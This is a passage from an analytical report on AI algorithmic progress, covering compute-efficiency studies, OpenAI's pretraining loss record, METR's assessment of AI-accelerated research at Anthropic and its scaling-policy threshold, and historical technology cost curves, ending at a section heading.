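Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested inventions of the 2010s and early 2020s on a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. It lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. Gundlach's team replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

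| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing the order of tokens (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which determines how signals pass through a layer | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

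No single change doubled efficiency. When Gundlach and colleagues put back the older versions of four components together, the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55. An old component probably works less well in a modern network than in the one people built it for, so replacing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

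They also compared the modern model with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before the Transformer, which reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. All the changes together, including the switch of design, gave a gain of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is

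7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76.

That is 290 times short of the 22,000 in the 2024 estimate.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The missing factor seems to come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α.

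The 1.9 is the loss they think no model could avoid on this text. The exponent α, which determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute C rises, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 1,700 times the compute for a Transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times for an LSTM (2^(1/0.067)), so each halving makes the Transformer's compute advantage 18 times larger.

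In the experiments, the Transformer's efficiency advantage rose from 7.9 times at an avoidable loss of 3.4 to 29 times at 2.5. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's, so the newer components help about equally at every size.

The Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and text also matters more at scale. Kaplan's recommendations work well for training runs of about the size he studied, and get steadily worse for larger ones. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

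| Source | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything that helps equally at all sizes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain. The total corresponds to 2.1 times a year, somewhat less than the 2024 estimate of 2.8. (The paper's first version gave 2.23, which some later discussions still quote.) A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and better data could account for much of it.

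The extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls "heroic", extends results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That is a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6 per year, so the annual rate varies less than the total. A more basic worry is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

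*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some independent support for the general idea. In tests on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights, three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. From the literature, Josephson's team estimated that the Transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. But they inferred the effect of scale mainly from published work and did not run the same test at several sizes, so Gundlach's experiments are better evidence on this point.

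### Why "algorithms or compute" is partly a false choice

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if training runs had never grown beyond 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. At the scale developers had reached by 2023, the inventions improved efficiency 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain is 37% of the 3,360-fold gain. The other 63% required both the inventions and the growth in compute, so it makes little sense to assign it to either one.

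This changes the earlier division of credit. If the same proportions held when efficiency triples each year, 59% of the growth in effective compute would come directly from compute, 15% would come from improvements that work at any size, and the remaining 26% would need both more compute and better algorithms. This is only an illustration, because the proportions come from 2012 to 2023 and rely on a shaky extrapolation, but it is closer to how the progress happened than a clean split between compute and algorithms.

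The gains from compute also depend on the algorithm. A thousandfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by 47% for a Transformer but only 37% for an LSTM. Without the Transformer, developers would have got less improvement for the same spending and might well have spent less.

Measured rates of algorithmic progress also depend on the design that new models are compared with. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new ideas. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no growth against an ordinary Transformer because it is always twice as efficient. A fast trend measured against an old design therefore does not guarantee that today's designs are getting better.

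If much of the gain in efficiency depends on scale, slower growth in compute would slow that gain too. It would also make new improvements harder to find, because some look useless in small tests. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory but seemed to offer little in 2019 because the models people tested were too small to run short of memory.

Tom Davidson argues that this doesn't hold researchers back much, because they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups now do frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale. This seems right, but Josephson partly concedes Davidson's point, since researchers who need experiments that are big by historical standards still don't need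 a full frontier run to test every idea.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how far a developer can get with less computing power. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, an eleventh of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and used weaker chips. Josephson credits a mixture-of-experts design, memory-saving attention and less precise arithmetic, and notes that the most valuable of these improvements work best at scale. DeepSeek-V3 still needed 671 billion weights.

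### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet both are Transformers with fairly similar designs. Ho finds a gain that large hard to explain with algorithms alone. He thinks better data accounts for much of the rest, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with making the best case for this.

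Millidge argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Studies that count only computing operations miss this change and attribute the improvement to algorithms. Spending on data supports his argument. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including the tasks and scorers for reinforcement learning. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, also did much better than their size would suggest.

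Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly known recipe for building a model and one public body of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse. Because some bodies of text are easier to predict than others, they could not compare the models by loss, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks.

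At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, text accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The 2019 text was nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a separate model to predict which pages would most improve performance.

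Patel and Han describe the gains from better recipes and better text as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, though, the gains overlap a good deal, as the components in Gundlach's experiments did. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives about 44, but going from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 recipe and text improved efficiency by only about 15 times in all, or 1.57 times a year.

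It's also unclear how well the result carries over to frontier models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design made larger runs possible by keeping training stable across thousands of chips, and a test with small models doesn't measure that benefit.

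This experiment can be reconciled with Gundlach's, which attributed most of the improvement to a change of design, if the Transformer was the main improvement of the 2010s and better data has contributed more than design changes since 2019. Gundlach and colleagues started with the LSTMs of 2012, while Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Gundlach's loss measurements also held the text fixed, so they could not show any benefit from better data.

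The data explanation also fits the recent record better than the one based on scale-dependent inventions. Those inventions help only when training runs grow, and Ho notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. But he isn't sure that better data is enough to explain the measured pace. Some of the estimates try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and they still find very fast progress.

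The word "data" also covers different things. It can mean text or worked solutions that a company buys from experts, a better filtering method, which is itself an algorithm, or material from models practising on checkable problems, which takes compute. Patel and Han's result mainly concerns filtering and extraction from the web. The web is a finite source, since developers can choose its best pages only once, and the experiment does not show whether synthetic text can replace it.

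### What the estimates leave out or count twice

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the popular estimates of algorithmic progress are much too high. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. His first estimate was three to five times, which he raised after readers pointed out improvements he had missed. He says he has no experience training language models.

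His objection to the 2024 estimate builds on Gundlach's results. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and only made them bigger until 2025, the estimate would have shown continuing algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed. This is a fair objection to calling the trend a stream of new ideas, but a weaker one to the number itself, because the models did need that much less compute than LSTMs would have.

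Byrnes also questions Dario Amodei's 2025 remark that efficiency was improving perhaps fourfold a year, because he suspects that some of this counts the same progress twice. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. The company doubles the number of chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, and someone else might multiply it by the doubling of chips to get a threefold gain. But the company is doing only twice as much useful computation as before. Gains of this kind are also limited, because a training run can't use more than 100% of the chips' theoretical speed.

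Byrnes assumes that Amodei's rate implies an improvement of at least 3,000 times in seven years, which he does not find credible. Some readers replied that Amodei meant only the current rate. Their reading is reasonable, because Amodei had cited an estimate from 2020 of 1.68 times a year and said that progress had probably sped up. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 to 4 over those seven years, it would average about 2.6, for a total improvement of roughly 800 times. This is still far more than tenfold, so Byrnes's question remains, though better data could explain a good part of the difference.

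Some improvements don't show up in these estimates. Byrnes lists methods that let models handle much longer inputs, which save memory more than arithmetic, and changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as using tools or working with images. A model that can read a whole codebase may be far more useful than one with the same loss that can't. So even if the estimates overstate how fast the basic algorithms improve, they may understate what research as a whole has contributed.

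As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open project. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of training, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (data) = 600.

Only the algorithms and the data count as compute efficiency in the usual sense. Together they give a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they can't confirm his account. But the whole saving apart from hardware is 100-fold, or about 1.9 a year, well below most published estimates. From Gundlach's results, one would expect a rate this slow for a model as small as GPT-2.

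### OpenAI's pretraining record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from outsiders working with small models or incomplete data. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published some of its own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They show how well each of OpenAI's pretrained models predicts text it did not see in training. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the text comes from OpenAI's internal code.

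Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The decline was far from steady. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a steep fall beginning with GPT-5.3. If that reading is right, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, which this measure leaves out.

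Pretraining research could have made progress in those years even though the line is flat. If a developer learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute and trains a smaller model, efficiency rises tenfold while the loss stays the same. The smaller model is cheaper to run and to train further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI seems to have used at least some of its gains this way.

The record suggests that effective compute in pretraining grew much less than the headline rates imply. By Kaplan's formula, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37, times the effective compute. The fivefold and threefold annual trends together would multiply it by 15 each year, or by about 3,400 in three years. The comparison is very rough, because Kaplan measured his exponent on ordinary text and no one knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. But the gap is so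 large that the two trends can't both describe what went into OpenAI's pretrained models over this period.

The flat stretch could also be partly an illusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an equally good model would have about 10% more loss per token, so a loss of 0.91 after the change would match 0.83 before it. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text.

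Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score on this measure doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could compare the two only because it had OpenAI's test text and splits text into tokens the same way. The lower loss also may not have caused the success in mathematics, since post-training was improving at the same time.

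OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the compute. Even OpenAI might struggle to separate them if the research produced methods that help mainly in very large training runs.

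## The view that AI now speeds up its own research

AI agents now write code, run experiments and read the results, so researchers can test more ideas in a year and find better algorithms and data sooner. Some people think this help has become a main cause of the current pace of AI progress. That would explain how progress could speed up while training compute stayed on its earlier trend.

OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete give this view moderate support, though the company attributes its 2026 pretraining gains more to research and compute than to automation. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its research from the inside in autumn 2026.

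### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon end it.

According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents over time, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data.

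The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR judges that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's because it is a judgement about the company's real pace, while the index's range covers only the statistical uncertainty in one measurement. Members of the team that did the work disagreed with each other, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text.

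Much of the acceleration appears only in models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of these, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. From the released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in its rate.

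METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute grew, but its growth would have had to speed up to explain the acceleration, at least if capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Faster growth in compute for experiments, which is a separate input, could still have contributed.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a big research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough, which would raise capability once and then leave the rate of progress as it was. It's less convincing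 against a series of breakthroughs, or against hiring that continued all year.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How much of the present pace AI supplies

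The 80% is a share of the acceleration, and it is easy to mistake for a share of progress. If Anthropic's pace is twice the old one, half of it is acceleration. AI assistance supplies 80% of that half, or 40% of the current pace. More generally, if the pace is *a* times the old one,

AI's share of the current pace = 0.8 × (a − 1) / a.

| Pace relative to the old one | AI's share of the current pace |
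|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% |
| 1.3 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 23% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 53% |

The rows far from 2 are rough, because METR presumably had a doubling in mind when it guessed 80%. The 80% is also uncertain. METR also says, more cautiously, that AI probably accounts for a majority of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for just over half of the increase, AI would account for about 25% of the new pace.

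This calculation adds the causes together, but they may multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, removing it would cut the pace by 1 − 2^(−0.8), or 43%, so it makes little difference whether the causes are added or multiplied.

The 40% applies to one company in the autumn of 2026. It would be lower for the whole year, since other causes mattered more at the start. Even if AI had supplied 80% of the extra progress throughout the year, that would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72 years of progress at the old rate, which is less than nine months. AI assistance can therefore be a main cause of the current pace without explaining much of the total progress since 2019, when the record begins.

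### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. This is the assessment's biggest weakness, because outsiders can look at the index and agree that something sped up, but they have to take METR's word for the cause.

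More openness might not have settled the matter. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the 80% is still hard to check. McCandlish says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much.

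Readers might also question Anthropic's and METR's motives. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. METR depends on AI companies for access to models and free use of them, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work.

I doubt this explains the result, one might be tempted to say, but the better evidence lies in what each party had claimed beforehand.

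Anthropic had publicly estimated a smaller acceleration than METR found. METR had expected little acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute. The finding matched neither organization's earlier view, so it deserves a fair amount of weight despite the redactions.

### One company and a possibly slow baseline

Epoch AI's index for the whole field has risen in a straight line since September 2024, which seems to conflict with a doubling at Anthropic. The difference is partly because the index follows released models and partly because Anthropic's result depends on the method. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

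A company's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best model in the field gains 14 points a year, and a company starts the year seven points behind and ends it level. The company has gained 21 points, 1.5 times the field's pace, although the best model improved no faster than before. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated Anthropic's acceleration.

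But catching up can explain only part of the progress, because a company already in the lead has no one to catch up with. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's best released model was within two points of the leader, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's three internal models were better than anything the public had seen.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, considered, as Todd had, whether a one-off jump in training compute explained Mythos Preview's scores. METR later saw Anthropic's compute records and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration.

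The same post raised another possibility that is harder to dismiss, that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own version of the index. The index also relies on tasks with checkable answers, so Anthropic's progress on messier work may have accelerated less. METR notes that the index could also err in the other direction, because its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

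There is a good case that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic to some degree, a weaker case that it has doubled the pace, and little evidence of a speedup in the rest of the industry.

### What people say about their own speed

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

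There are good reasons to distrust such answers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

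The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. It is much weaker evidence of how useful AI is now, because the tools date from early 2025 and the programmers already knew their projects unusually well. When METR collected new data with later tools, it thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than before. It struggled to measure by how much, because many of them no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

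AI can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (both figures are medians). Someone with a fast assistant may take on many small jobs that were not worth doing before, which add more to speed than to value. Participants also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. If they are right, AI was already contributing a little during METR's baseline period, and the 40% slightly understates its share of the current pace.

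Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reports but have problems of their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that even so, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple model shows how the argument can work. Suppose a researcher's output is

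output = code^w × other work^(1 − w),

where w is the weight of coding. If the other work stays the same and w is one-third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or exactly twice the output. If w is one-half, it gives 2.8 times.

Kwa's assumption about quality matters a great deal. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold, and the gain with a weight of one-third falls from 2 to about 1.6. METR's *Notes* include a test in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions to benchmark problems that had passed the automatic tests. Anthropic counts only code that it has merged into its software, which removes some of the bad code but doesn't correct for wordiness. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

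### From faster researchers to faster progress

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that faster researchers improve only compute efficiency, while capability also depends on training compute, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so working 12 times as fast doesn't let them make discoveries 12 times as fast.

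Her simple model gives researchers' labour and compute for experiments equal weight. If AI multiplies labour by m and experiment compute stays on its old trend, efficiency improves √m times as fast. The pace of overall progress, relative to the old one, is then

pace = s + (1 − s) × √m,

where s is the share of the old progress that came from training compute. That share was 59% if efficiency used to triple each year and 41% if it used to grow tenfold.

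| Increase in researchers' labour | Pace if compute's share was 59% | Pace if compute's share was 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 2.0 | 2.5 |

By this model, Kwa's doubling of researchers' productivity would have sped up Anthropic's progress in the spring by only about 20%, while the twelvefold increase would at least double the pace. Cotra adds that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, she estimates that the present pace requires a roughly tenfold increase in labour, and notes that this closely matches what the employees say.

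The match is encouraging, but it only weakly confirms the poll, because the model can give figures from 4 to 27 depending on the weights. Cotra herself calls her estimate very uncertain. Suppose efficiency has to improve 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers' labour must then rise 7.3-fold if the weights are equal, fourfold if labour has a weight of 0.7, and 27-fold if it has a weight of 0.3.

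How to interpret the polls also depends on what respondents mean by productivity. In the spring, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation, in which AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Its author thought a gain that large very unlikely. Cotra's tenfold figure uses this strict definition, but an employee who answers a Slack poll may only mean that coding takes a twelfth of the time.

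### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two things:

- Overall capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
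- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches this point. The company therefore has a reason not to declare that it has reached it.

Anthropic's public statements during 2026 suggested that it was approaching the threshold. In its August risk report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, it estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and it later gave 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. In early November, it wrote in its share-offering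 documents, quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR thinks Anthropic was slow to recognize the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR as saying the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

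METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully.

Cotra reads METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This is plausible but not certain. METR's best estimate is about a doubling, so there is a fair chance that the true figure is just below 2. The threshold also uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, which could be higher than Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025.

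A stricter reading would require AI alone to add as much progress as the entire old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and a is the total pace as a multiple of the old one, then 0.8 × (a − 1) must equal 1, so a would have to be 2.25. That is above METR's best estimate but within its range. Anthropic's rule, as Cotra describes it, doesn't require this much. McCandlish has promised a separate report with the company's own analysis of where it stands.

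### Assistance and a model that builds its successor

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR's assessment doesn't show a model building the next one by itself, and McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

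The Indian Express reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Anthropic may already be in the early stages of recursive self-improvement in the broader sense, in which each AI helps more with building the next.

The difference matters for speed because people limit how much assistance can achieve. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a project and does it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project goes faster by a factor of

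1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If AI does 90% of the work 12 times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes only 5.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could go at most 10 times as fast. If people did only 1% of the work, the limit would be 100 times. If they did none, only the machines and the experiments would limit the speed.

The formula gives another reason to doubt the employees' twelvefold figure. For a fixed set of tasks, a twelvefold gain requires AI to do at least 11/12 of the work, or about 92%, even if it does its share instantly. That is hard to reconcile with research in which AI is mainly an assistant. The employees may have been thinking of a different mix of tasks, with many more that AI does well.

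In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may not accurately rate how much a model contributed.

The increase is still striking. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from a few months of data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Neither this target nor Todd's extrapolation is strong evidence about when people will stop being necessary. AI probably took over the easiest work first, so the rest may take longer.

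## How fast other technologies improved

So far, this report has mostly compared AI with its own past. To tell whether its pace is unusual, we need to compare it with other technologies on a common measure. The fairest measure is cost, because using an AI model costs money, as transistors and solar panels do. We can compare how quickly a fixed amount of AI performance gets cheaper with how quickly a fixed amount of another technology does. Capability scores don't allow such a comparison, because nobody can say whether a gain of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index is faster than a 10% yearly fall in the price of solar panels.

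### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−kt),

where p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years and k is the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put k at 0.50 for transistors, from 38 years of data. A transistor that costs $1 today would then cost e^(−0.5), or 61 cents, next year and e^(−5), or two-thirds of a cent, in ten years. The cost halves every ln 2 / 0.50, or 1.4, years.

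Wright's law is older and comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this an experience curve:

p(x) = p₁ × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production (all the units ever made) and p₁ is the cost of the first one. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, that is 0.80, a fall of 20%. A factory whose 1,000th unit cost $100 would make its 2,000th for $80, its 4,000th for $64 and its 8,000th for $51.

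The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better ways of making a fixed design. People now apply his law to products whose designs change completely. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives Ford's Model T as a good fit to the law, and that example is closer to the kind of improvement Wright considered.

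Under Moore's law, costs fall as time passes, however much anyone produces. Under Wright's law, they fall only if someone keeps producing. In practice it's hard to tell which law is right, because production tends to grow exponentially as well. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), costs that follow Wright's law also fall steadily over time, at the rate

k = w × g.

Suppose w is 0.32 and production doubles every two years, so that g is 0.35. Then k is 0.11, and someone who looked only at prices over time would see them fall steadily by just over 10% a year.

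The Second World War offers a rare way to separate the effect of accumulated experience from that of time, because military needs determined how much factories made. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite a study by Lafond and colleagues which found that the two contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products. If AI is similar, part of its fall in cost would slow if spending and use grew less rapidly.

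### How far ahead one can trust a trend

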